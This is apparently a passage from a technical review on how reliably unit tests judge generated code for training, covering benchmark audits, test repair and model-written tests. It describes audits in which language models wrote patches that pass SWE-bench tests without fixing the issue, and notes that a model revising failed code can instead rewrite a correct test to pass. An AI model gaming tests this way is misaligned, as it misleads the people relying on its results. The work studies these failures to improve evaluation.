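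A trainer who knows the approximate false positive rate can use the pass rate to estimate what share of the passing programs are wrong. If the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, then on a problem where one sample in eight passes, 37% of the passing programs are wrong. If only one in 20 passes, wrong programs can account for all the passes.

The HumanEval and MBPP measurements depend on the extended tests being right, but those tests are sometimes wrong. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. These failures occurred mainly because the code that compared outputs crashed on large numbers. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that a small model wrote during reinforcement learning and that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones. Only 48% were verifiably wrong. Some published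 false positive rates may therefore be too high, though the ceiling remains whenever any wrong program can pass.

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what happens with tests written by models. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), replacing a 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one changed selection accuracy by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+, with 500 candidates per task. The generated tests still missed behaviour that distinguishes wrong programs from correct ones. Stroebl and colleagues also suggest that weak models with imperfect tests cannot produce training data good enough for competitive reasoning models, but they did not run a training experiment.

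### What a pass leaves unmeasured

A program that gives the right output on every input can still be unsuitable as a training example. Ordinary unit tests do not measure the following properties, but other checks can.

**Efficiency.** A slow program can pass tests that use only small inputs. One HumanEval task asks for a string of numbers separated by spaces, and Stroebl and colleagues show a program that builds the string piece by piece in a loop. It passed the original tests but timed out on larger inputs in the extended tests, which allowed one second or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever was longer. Efficiency can therefore be measured directly by comparing a program's running time on large inputs with that of a good solution.

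**Security.** A function can return the right value and still let an attacker run commands through its input. Fuzzing looks for such faults by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) gives a statistical method for estimating the risk that a vulnerability remains after fuzzing has found none, though the estimate covers only faults the fuzzer could recognise.

Stroebl and colleagues measured readability by asking models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments, then counting how often passing programs obeyed them. For every model and every rule, programs that passed only the original tests obeyed less often than programs that also passed the extended tests. These rules are easy to check automatically, but they don't measure whether the code is well organised.

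A model can reach a right answer through a wrong argument, and training on the full response then reinforces that argument too. Rao and colleagues call such answers lucky guesses. Their method removes the final answer and checks whether the model reaches it again from the reasoning alone. This catches reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer, but it can miss a consistent mistake. Human review is more reliable but much more expensive.

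### What can cause a fail

A fail can come from the program, the tests, the problem description or the machine.

| Cause | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program | Program C removes only one occurrence | Confirm that a trusted solution passes |
| Wrong expected output | A test for task 11 expects "helo" instead of "heo" | Compare with several independent solutions |
| Invalid input | A test uses an empty list although the task promises at least one item | Check inputs against the stated limits |
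| Several valid answers | A task accepts any shortest route, but the test lists only one | Check the answer's properties instead of its exact text |
| Time limit | A correct program runs on an overloaded machine | Rerun it with more time |
| Output format | A program prints "Yes" instead of "YES" | Compare outputs after removing such differences |
| Unstable test | The result depends on the order of strings in a Python set, which can change between runs | Run the same program several times |
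| Vague description | Program D takes its arguments in the other order | Check whether the description settles the question |

Several of these faults occur in widely used data. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems from ByteDance and M-A-P, cites findings that many CodeContests tests violate the problem's constraints and so fail correct programs. It checks generated inputs with a separate validator and uses special checkers for problems with several valid outputs. In mathematics, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common grading script that looks for "The answer is" followed by a number, and marks many correct solutions wrong because they phrase the answer differently.

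Each added test can only reject more programs, so adding tests can lower the false positive rate but never raise it, though the new tests may also reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the added tests lowered the pass rate of known correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems. Some of the new tests broke a hidden constraint, and others exposed unclear output rules. Tests that models write from a specification can be much worse. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the correct human implementation passed such suites in only 30% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

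Bayes' rule applies to fails as well. The share of failing programs that are wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p) + (1-\tau)p}.$$

A failing program is less likely to be wrong on an easy problem, where most samples are correct, than on a hard one. If the tests pass 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, a failing program is almost certainly wrong when 1% of samples are correct, but only 16% of failing programs are wrong when 99% of samples are correct.

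In rejection sampling, an occasional false negative removes only one training example, and another sample may replace it. A fault that rejects every correct program is worse, because more sampling cannot help and any program that passes must be wrong.

### What error messages, per-test results and coverage add

A verdict is a single bit, so it doesn't show which of the eight causes in the table produced it. Programs C and D both fail all three tests for task 11, so even their per-test results are identical, but their outputs differ. On the first test, C returns "helo", which suggests a missed removal, while D returns "l", its second argument unchanged, which suggests swapped arguments. A plain Python `assert` reports only that the comparison failed, so the test harness has to record the returned value separately.

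*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning can use this kind of information. After a failed attempt at a CodeContests problem, the model saw error messages and results from the public tests and could try again, up to three attempts in total. Private tests helped decide the final verdict, partly so that the model could not succeed by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

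| Model | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Feedback hardly helped the models before training but brought large gains afterward. The trained models were using the content of the feedback, since their repairs succeeded much less often when the researchers replaced it with feedback on a program for an unrelated problem. On their first attempts, the trained models also produced wrong output less often but exceeded the time limit more often, which a pass rate alone would not show.

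Results for each test can show whether a program fails everywhere or only on a difficult case. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by a Qwen3 model and found mainly two kinds. Most programs passed the permissive tests, which check basic behaviour, and most failed the stringent ones, which may check unusual cases. A program that fails one stringent test is probably closer to correct than one that fails them all. But a test that nearly every program fails may have the wrong expected output, so a trainer needs to inspect it before relying on it.

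Coverage records which parts of a program the tests execute. In program A, the line that handles a missing character never runs during the three tests, so a pass provides no evidence that this line works. A coverage report would show that the line was not run. But coverage cannot detect a case that the program fails to handle. Any test of program B executes its entire one-line body, so coverage is complete even if the program leaves out a case.

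*Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) addresses this problem by extracting expected behaviours and looking for those that no test checks. It estimates that 71% of the behaviours its tool flagged as untested were real gaps in the suites. For task 11, the expected behaviour would be to remove exactly two occurrences from a string that contains more.

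## How reliable the tests are in different problem sets

Published error rates for tests measure different things. The AlphaCode paper gives the share of passing programs that are wrong and calls it the false positive rate. Later papers on contest problems use that name for the share of wrong programs that pass. Audits of repository tasks often count the tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong program. These numbers can differ widely. On a hard problem, where few sampled programs are correct, most passing programs can be wrong even if only a small share of wrong programs pass.

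| Problem set | Problems | Tests per problem | Origin of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | 3 | Crowdworkers |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 105 | Automatic generation |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 | Written by hand |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | About 80 times HumanEval's | Automatic generation |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21 | Contest and practice websites |
| CodeContests, training part | 13,328 | 96 | Contest websites, plus altered copies |
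| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | Varies | Partly experts, partly automatic |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Varies | Developers who fixed the issue |

### Short functions

Li and colleagues audited HumanEval while building AlphaCode. They drew 200 programs per problem from their one-billion-parameter model, picked 50 of the problems it solved, and read one passing program for each. They judged 30% of these programs to be incorrect. With only 50 programs, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 44%.

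Iyengar's almost identical figure, 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, is instead the share of GPT-4o's *wrong* programs that pass the tests. GPT-4o writes few wrong programs, so a much smaller share of its passing programs are wrong.

EvalPlus, the project by Liu, Xia and colleagues that produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+, generates new test inputs by altering existing ones and takes the expected outputs from a reference solution, so an error in the reference solution can make the tests wrong too. The project's issue tracker lists wrong reference solutions and wrong tests for individual MBPP+ tasks.

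Zhang checked whether programs that pass the original MBPP tests but fail the extended ones are actually wrong. For one small model, 48% of these programs were verifiably wrong, and for two other small models the shares were 45% and 63%. The extended tests therefore catch many real errors, but failing only the extended tests is weak evidence that a program is wrong. The two suites have no test in common on 313 of the 378 tasks, so a trainer who wants the stricter check has to run both.

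### Contest problems

Contest organisers write demanding tests but seldom release them in full. Codeforces, for example, cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters, so tests copied from the site lack the large inputs that expose slow programs.

To fill the gaps in CodeContests, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs by changing numbers or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct human programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They continued until each problem had 200 new tests or they had used ten hours of processor time on it. They then repeated their audit, reading one passing program for each of 50 solved problems.

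| Problem set | Tests per problem | Passing programs that are wrong | Passing programs that are wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before repair | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after repair | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The fall from 62% to 4% is large even for such a small sample, and more striking because the team generated a million programs per CodeContests problem. Heavy sampling tends to turn up more wrong programs that pass. But the 4% describes the validation problems, which a trainer would not normally use. The team discarded validation and test problems that had too few tests or the same expected output for every test. The training problems did not go through this filter and have fewer than half as many tests, so the share of wrong programs among those that pass is probably higher there.

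The audit also found that 42% of the passing programs were correct but too slow, even after the repair. The audit covered only the original version of APPS, so the 60% figure can't be assumed to hold for the cleaned version, APPS+.

The repair also introduced invalid inputs, which this audit could not detect because it covered only programs that passed. Contest problems restrict their inputs, for instance to graphs without cycles, and an altered input can violate those restrictions. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks inputs against the stated limits. Only 67% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed validation, even though 30 correct programs had agreed on each test.

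Wang and colleagues then ran human programs with known verdicts on 10,166 of the problems. On more than 4,000 of them, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid inputs and the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. A trainer would get little usable training data from these problems.

If the tests for 4,000 of the 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct programs, the average acceptance rate cannot exceed 65%, but *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 85% for the same tests. The gap may arise partly because Cai, Zhu and colleagues first dropped any supposedly correct program that failed the example tests. Differences in output checkers may also contribute. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, by a team at Meta, reports figures closer to Wang and colleagues' result.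 When the team reran human solutions on the original tests, only 3,928 of 6,706 problems remained. Whatever the exact rate, a trainer should run known correct programs through the tests before sampling from a model.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from recent contests and updates them over time. Wang and colleagues say it has better test coverage than MBPP or HumanEval, because experts designed some of its tests around the pitfalls of particular problems. They used it to score trained models but did not measure how often its tests give wrong results.

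### Repairing the contest tests

Wang and colleagues replaced the CodeContests tests entirely. A language model writes a generator, which is a program that produces inputs of a requested size and type, and about 20 commands for running it. The validator rejects bad inputs and reports what is wrong, and the model revises the generator. A separate checker handles problems with several right answers. Running every command once gives about 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in CodeContests. The smaller suites still classified both correct and wrong programs reliably on over 80% more problems than the CodeContests suites did. Checking this took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

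Cai and colleagues added feedback from real programs. GPT-5 writes the first tests, which are then run on human-written programs already labelled correct or wrong. Where the results don't match the labels, GPT-5 revises the test generator, up to three times. The rates below come from their comparison.

| Tests | Tests per problem | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
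| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| CodeContests+, each command run once | 25 | 85.7% | 14.0% |
| CodeContests+, each command run five times | 97 | 83.8% | 10.7% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.4% | 9.1% |

If 10% of a model's samples are correct, these rates imply that 34% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests would be correct, compared with 52% for CodeContests-O. Those figures assume that the model's mistakes resemble the human mistakes in the labelled pool. The comparison also favours CodeContests-O, because its tests were revised using the same pool on which they were scored.

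*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the code of one program at a time that the CodeContests+ tests had wrongly accepted, and asked for a valid input on which the program fails. The model first looks for flaws in the validator and the checker and fixes them. While searching for a failing input, it can run the program on small inputs to check for suspected bugs. Experts had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems, and all 600 new tests in a sample were valid.

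Adding CodeHacker's tests to CodeContests+ cut the false positive rate from 14.3% to 3.7% on 1,000 problems with ordinary output comparison, and from 16.0% to 4.0% on 1,000 problems that need a special checker. About 96% of correct programs passed both before and after. Part of the improvement is expected because the new tests target incorrect programs already known to pass the old ones. A model trained later may make mistakes that none of those programs contain. These rates also come from a different sample and a different checker than Cai and colleagues used, so they do not show that CodeHacker's tests are better than CodeContests-O.

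*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* shows how much data can be lost when tests are carefully repaired. For each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote ten input generators, each of which produced 15 inputs. The team kept a set of 15 only if at least two verified human programs agreed on every output. The resulting tests cut the mean false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11% but made correct programs fail on 134 of 257 problems.

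A "correct" program that fails a new test may have been wrong all along and passed earlier only because the old tests were weak. The team could not check hundreds of thousands of tests by hand, so it set thresholds. It dropped a test if more than 20% of the correct programs timed out on it or more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer, with a limit on how many tests each problem could lose. It dropped a whole problem if more than 25% of the correct programs still failed or more than 5% of the wrong ones still passed. Together with earlier cleaning steps, this reduced 12,275 problems to 2,723. The researchers warn that strict filtering can favour easy problems whose original tests were already good enough.

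### Training on the repaired tests

All the training results for these repairs come from reinforcement learning, not rejection sampling. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model once with CodeContests tests and once with CodeContests+ tests, using only problems on which the CodeContests+ tests were accurate. The model trained with CodeContests+ tests scored higher on LiveCodeBench, by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones.

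Cai and colleagues saw larger differences with a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 25.1%.

| Tests used as the reward | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
|---|---|
| CodeContests | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, each command run once | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, each command run five times | 29.6% |
| CodeContests-O | 34.6% |

The gain from CodeContests-O is hard to dismiss, but in the table, more accurate verdicts do not consistently come with better models. The small CodeContests+ suites were more accurate than the original tests by both of Cai and colleagues' measures, but training on them gave a slightly lower score. Shi and colleagues report higher LiveCodeBench scores after training a 4-billion-parameter model with CodeHacker's tests, but on MBPP, Zhang found almost no benefit from training on the extended tests.

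Fixing tests that reject correct programs might help rejection sampling less than reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling only leaves a wrongly rejected program out of the training data, while reinforcement learning can push the model away from a good solution. But on problems where the old tests rejected nearly everything, both methods gain new training data.

### Repository tasks

In a repository task, the model receives a codebase and a description of an issue, and its candidate program is a patch, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change developers made to fix the issue. Some tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that existing features still work. Because the developers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix, the tests can miss mistakes in other patches or require details that aren't in the issue description.

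One issue from Django, a Python web framework, shows the first problem. Resolving it requires changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The password must be a string, so the developers' patch converts it to one. The test only uses a password that is already a string, and 25 patches without the conversion passed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a systematic way to find others. A language model writes tests for the code around each fix, then writes wrong patches that still pass, and then writes tests to reject those patches. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues tried to loosen tests that were tied to the developers' own fix, but some rejected patches may still be valid alternatives.

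In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) counted tasks instead of patches. A language model tried to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the issue, and a passing patch counted if it behaved differently from the reference patch on the same inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, the tests accepted such a patch in 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 57.8%. Both models saw part of the reference patch, and without it the stronger one succeeded on 32.0%. In R2E-Gym, a training collection built from real code changes, the tests accepted such a patch in 2 to 4 of 16 tasks.

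Other papers still cite an earlier version of this audit, which gave a range of 25% to 28.5%. Rajan lowered the SWE-bench figure after finding that the patches flagged as wrong on three of the 14 tasks were the developers' own fix. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from another audit, in which the tests for 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted at least one incorrect patch. Such a count can only rise as attackers try harder, so it shows that the tests can accept incorrect patches but not how often ordinary samples exploit this.

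For rejection sampling, Rajan's audit of existing training data is more informative. SWE-smith, a collection of repository tasks with deliberately inserted bugs, comes with 5,016 agent runs that were kept because their final patches passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference patches and found that 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the issue describes. A language model reviewed the differences, dismissed many as harmless ordering or formatting, and judged 6.9% of the patches wrong. In similar data from R2E-Gym, it judged 5.4% wrong. No person checked the judgments for either dataset. These percentages leave out patches identical to the reference, so the share among all passing patches is slightly lower.

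The gap between 19.4% and 6.9% also suggests caution about the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, because how many passing patches are counted as wrong depends heavily on which differences from the reference count as errors.

#### Tests that reject correct patches

SWE-bench Verified was created partly to remove tasks whose tests might reject a valid patch. To build it, 93 annotators rated 1,699 SWE-bench tasks on this and other criteria, and 500 tasks remained. *RoboBugBench* notes that this review did not measure how often the tests accept a wrong patch.

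Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found that many tasks still have tests that a reasonable correct patch could fail. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and both judged this to be true of 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In one of these tasks, a date field crashes when someone enters a huge year. According to the issue, a patch only has to stop the crash, but it passes the test only if the field returns the string "0-0-0".

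On tasks that people had already assessed, the two models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. As a further check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they did the same for tasks that neither model had flagged, where 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher pass rate on flagged tasks supports the flags, although some of the patches that passed may still be wrong.

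OpenAI audited 138 tasks that it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct patches. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark.

| Problem set | Passing patches that are wrong | Tasks that accept a wrong patch | Tasks that may reject a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% (Yu and colleagues) | 22.4% to 57.8% (Rajan) | 23% (Aggarwal and Hu) |
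| SWE-bench Pro, original | | | 35% (Aggarwal and Hu) |
| SWE-bench Pro, repaired | | 23% (Rajan) | |
| R2E-Gym | 5.4% (Rajan) | 2 to 4 of 16 (Rajan) | |
| SWE-smith | 6.9% (Rajan) | | |

#### Repairing repository tests

Rajan used a language model to write tests that would reject wrong patches, but 65 of the 105 tests that ran properly also rejected the reference patch. Using a model to judge whether the tests worked was little help. In one run, the model marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

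Having people repair the tasks works better, but it is slow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reduced SWE-bench Pro from 731 tasks to 642, and its engineers spent 404 hours repairing or discarding 480 of the originals. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 of the remaining tasks and succeeded on 23.

When a test checks for a detail that the task description doesn't state, changing the description can be safer than changing the test. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does this for SWE-Gym, a training collection, by adding the missing requirements to the descriptions and leaving nearly all the tests alone. The researchers accepted a repair only if it did not give away the solution and the task then passed a fresh audit. Of 588 attempts, 184 met both conditions.

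### What predicts reliable verdicts

The number of tests alone is a poor measure of how reliable they are. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, tests from a set with 40 per problem accepted wrong programs and rejected correct ones less often than tests from a set with 97. Running the CodeContests+ generators five times instead of once caught more wrong programs but also rejected more correct ones. An extra test helps only if it checks something the others don't, and it may itself be wrong. Averages can also mislead, since a collection that averages 20 tests per problem may include many problems with only two.

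A problem set's difficulty doesn't predict the quality of its tests. Agents solve a much smaller share of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, but Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks and a similar share of 150 sampled Pro tasks.

A better sign is that someone has run the tests on many independent programs already known to be correct or wrong. This shows how often the tests reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. On problems that need a special checker, Shi and colleagues raised the share of correct programs that passed from 95.5% to 96.6% by improving the checker. They then cut the false positive rate from 16.0% to 4.0% by adding inputs aimed at specific wrong programs.

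Contest problems are well suited to checking tests against known solutions, because CodeContests-O has an average of 309 correct and 594 wrong human-written programs per problem. A repository task usually has a single reference patch. If that patch passes, the tests accept one correct solution, but they may still reject others. Repository tests are therefore harder to repair, and the wording of the task matters more, because the description is the only basis for deciding which other patches are correct.

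The error rate of even well-checked tests varies, as the jump from 22.4% to 57.8% with a stronger attacker shows. A trainer can get a more relevant estimate by sampling programs from the model to be trained, running the passing programs on a second, stricter suite, and reading some of those on which the suites disagree.

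## When the model writes its own tests

A language model can generate thousands of programming problems, but they come without tests. Trainers usually have a model write the tests too, which makes training data cheap to produce. However, a model that misreads a problem may write a wrong program and then a test that accepts it.

### The recipes for Code Llama and Llama 3

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring et al., 2023) used model-written tests to build training data for a family of Meta models. Llama 2 70B, a general language model, wrote 62,000 interview-style programming questions, of which about 52,000 remained after exact duplicates were removed. Code Llama 7B then wrote unit tests and ten solutions for each question, and the team kept the first solution that passed. This produced about 14,000 examples, so nearly three in four questions yielded none. The team used the 7B model because, for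 the same compute, generating more solutions with it gave better results than generating fewer with the 34B model.

The 7B model learned from its own programs through rejection sampling, while the larger models learned from the 7B model's programs. The 7B and 13B models generally scored higher on HumanEval and MBPP when trained with these examples than without them. The full fine-tuning, which also used a large collection of chat data, raised HumanEval pass@1 from 33.5% to 34.8% for the 7B model and from 36.0% to 42.7% for the 13B model, but lowered it from 48.8% to 41.5% for the 34B model.

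Meta used a more elaborate loop for Llama 3 in 2024. Data from a larger model had clearly improved the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training the largest version, with 405 billion, on its own output did not help and could make it worse, so Meta added feedback from running the code. The model invented problems based on snippets of real code, solved them and wrote unit tests. A parser and a linter, which flags likely mistakes without running the program, also checked each solution. When a solution failed, Meta gave the model the error output and had it try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million in all, and repeated the process over several rounds.

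When a test failed, the model could change either the code or the test. It needs to be able to change tests because they are often wrong, but this also lets it overwrite a correct one. In task 11, suppose the model writes program B, which deletes every occurrence of the character, and a test that expects "helollol" for the input "hellolloll". B fails the test, as it should. The model can then repair B or change the expected output to "heoo", and either change would make the test pass.

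### Why agreement does not show correctness

The model may also make the same mistake in both the program and the test, without any revision. If it reads task 11 as a request to delete every occurrence, it will write program B and a test that expects "heoo". This test accepts B and rejects the correct program A, while the original MBPP tests accept both.

A toy calculation shows how much shared misreadings weaken the filter. Suppose a model misreads a problem 20% of the time when it writes code and 20% of the time when it writes tests, always in the same way, and makes no other mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that the tests contain the misreading if the program does. This is also the false positive rate. Both are wrong with probability $0.2q$ and both are right with probability $0.6 + 0.2q$, so

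$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.6 + 0.2q}{0.6 + 0.4q}.$$

| Chance that the tests repeat the program's misreading | Programs that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 60% | 84% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

If a model's tests repeat every error in its programs, all the programs pass and the filter removes none of them. The pass rate rises as the tests miss more errors, so a high pass rate on self-written tests can come from good programs or from useless tests.

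*CodeT* (2022) is an early method for choosing among candidate programs using model-written tests. It runs every program on every test and favours programs that pass many tests and agree with many other programs. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, point out that this assumes errors in the code and the tests are uncorrelated. If the errors are independent, a wrong test rarely matches a wrong program, so agreement is good evidence that a program is correct. But if the model often misreads the problem in the same way, it produces a large group of wrong programs and tests that agree with each other, and the method favours that group.

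In *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5 million examples, test results for the same solution are strongly correlated. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote both the solutions and ten tests for each, and most solutions pass all ten tests or none. In a random sample of 500,000 examples, the average pass rate was 72.4%. If every test passed independently with that probability, only 4% of solutions would pass all ten, and about three in a million would fail all ten.

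Ahmad and colleagues attribute the peak at 100% to self-consistency bias, in which a model that generates a solution is also likely to judge it correct. Correct solutions with correct tests would also pass everything, so this peak doesn't prove bias. They attribute the peak at 0% to wrong tests and to solutions that can't run in practice, for example because they time out.

Filtering with these tests helped very little. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% on HumanEval+ after training on 500,000 examples that passed, compared with 77.8% for random examples and 75.3% for examples that failed every test. Training on examples that the 32-billion-parameter model had given top marks worked better, at 80.5%, although the same model had written the solutions. Ahmad and colleagues explain that their test filter discards whole questions, including some with correct solutions and faulty tests,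 so it increases correctness but reduces variety. Meta had a similar problem with Llama 3, where a strict model-based filter at first lowered benchmark scores by removing too many difficult prompts. In SelfCodeAlign, where the model wrote several responses per task, filtering with its own tests added 3.6 points.

### An experiment with planted misreadings

Shared errors are hard to study because nobody knows in advance which ones a model makes. Chauhan and colleagues therefore planted two in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it to read "at most n" as "less than n", and to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" item. Asked how many of the prices 4, 9, 7, 9 and 12 are at most 9, the altered model would answer two instead of four. The model gave the misread answer to "at most" questions in 92% of samples after strong planting and in 75% after weak planting.

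The researchers then ran rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, they asked the model for 3,000 new tasks. For each task, the model wrote a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it and one call to that program. It then tried eight times to predict the output from the specification and the call, without seeing the program. The researchers compared these predictions with an answer key, which plays the same role as the expected output in a unit test. They kept tasks on which one to seven predictions matched the key, and fine-tuned the model on the matching attempts. Since this trained the model to predict outputs rather than write programs, the results apply only indirectly to code generation.

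In one version of the loop, the answer key came from running the model's own program. In another, the model from before the planting wrote a separate program for the same specification, and that program's output became the key. The table gives the share of correct answers on held-out "at most" questions after three rounds.

| Run | Before training | Key from the model's own program | Key from the original model's program |
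|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Running the model's own code could not correct the error because the code contained it. In an audit of 1,302 "at most" tasks, the model's program gave the misread answer every time. With answer keys from the original model, the first strong run reached 0.88 after six rounds. That is an upper bound on what a second source of answers can achieve, since the researchers knew the original model did not have the planted misreading. In practice, a trainer doesn't know which errors to avoid when choosing a second model.

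Answer keys produced by running code did correct two errors about Python itself that nobody had planted in the original model. For example, the model usually expected `round` to turn 54.5 into 55, but Python returns 54. After three rounds of training, this error fell from about 61% of samples to 4% in both runs. Running the code provides a check on what `round` does that is independent of the model, but it can't check what "at most" means in an English sentence.

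#### Errors that the filter could not reach

A correct key doesn't help if the model never matches it. After planting, the model counted from zero in 99% to 100% of samples on "k-th smallest" questions. In the first round of one run, the original model's program gave the right key for 395 of the 428 tasks of this kind, but only one of them fell within the pass band. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts will include it on about 0.8% of tasks. After six rounds, the model still counted from zero in 96% of samples.

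In a later run, the same error started to become less frequent after the model had trained on only eight such tasks, and it fell to 61% by the fifth round. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that more samples, hints or a demonstration from a teacher could start the correction, but did not test these.

#### New errors in place of the old one

Correcting the "at most" error introduced a new one. In nearly all the training tasks, the limit itself appeared in the list, so every correction taught the model to count an extra value. The researchers also tested lists that did not contain the limit, where the old misreading gives the right answer. On these lists, the model increasingly counted the next larger number too, and one sample counted a price of 17 as at most 16. In the run with the best correction, a test of the original error alone would have shown almost complete success, but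 the share of answers that were too high on these lists rose from 7% to 46% over six rounds.

Selecting solutions by their final answer may have contributed. Of the 840 training solutions that the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total, and 29% began by stating the misreading. The planting may also have contributed, because in all its "at most" examples the list included the limit.

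The researchers tried to fill the gap by asking the model for tasks in which the limit is missing from the list. None of the 2,061 tasks that they could check were of this kind. The model often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that the limit itself doesn't count. That wording makes the misread answer correct, so even an answer key from another model will agree with it. The original model wrote the requested kind of task 27% of the time, but it also often changed the specification. A separate source of answers is not enough if the model being trained still writes the questions.

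### Attempts to improve the tests

Some methods try to improve the tests by training the model to write them, by using more of them, or by replacing suspicious ones.

#### Training the model to write tests

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B was much worse at writing tests than programs. On MBPP, 38.6% of its programs passed the benchmark's tests, but the reference solutions passed only 18.6% of its test suites. That rose to 31.4% when the model reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over several predictions of each output. Even so, using these better tests to choose among several programs lowered accuracy to 35.0%.

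Sol-Ver trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model generated programs and tests for about 103,000 invented problems. If a program passed a whole suite, the method treated both as correct and fine-tuned the model on them. It then applied DPO. The bad examples were programs that failed those tests and expected outputs that contradicted them. In the first round, only 45% of problems had a program that passed a whole suite.

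| After three rounds | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the benchmark's tests | 38.6% → 41.0% | 18.2% → 27.2% |
| Expected outputs that are right | 42.7% → 51.8% | 20.1% → 41.5% |
| Wrong programs that pass the model's tests | 12.8% → 9.6% | 20.8% → 18.6% |

The model's expected outputs improved more than its programs. In a problem that converts seconds to whole minutes, its first-round test expected 3 minutes for 3,781 seconds, and by the third round it expected the correct 63. On LiveCodeBench, most of the improvement in both programs and expected outputs came from the first fine-tuning step, so part of it may come from learning the format. The share of correct expected outputs there doubled, but the false positive rate barely fell. Even with a correct expected output, a test exposes a faulty program only if its input triggers the fault.

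Lin and colleagues also tried looser passing requirements. When they counted a program as good if it passed at least one test, the number of DPO pairs doubled to about 25,500, but MBPP accuracy fell to 36.0%, below that of the starting model. Requiring programs to pass more than 75% of the tests worked about as well as requiring them to pass all of them.

#### Using more tests per problem

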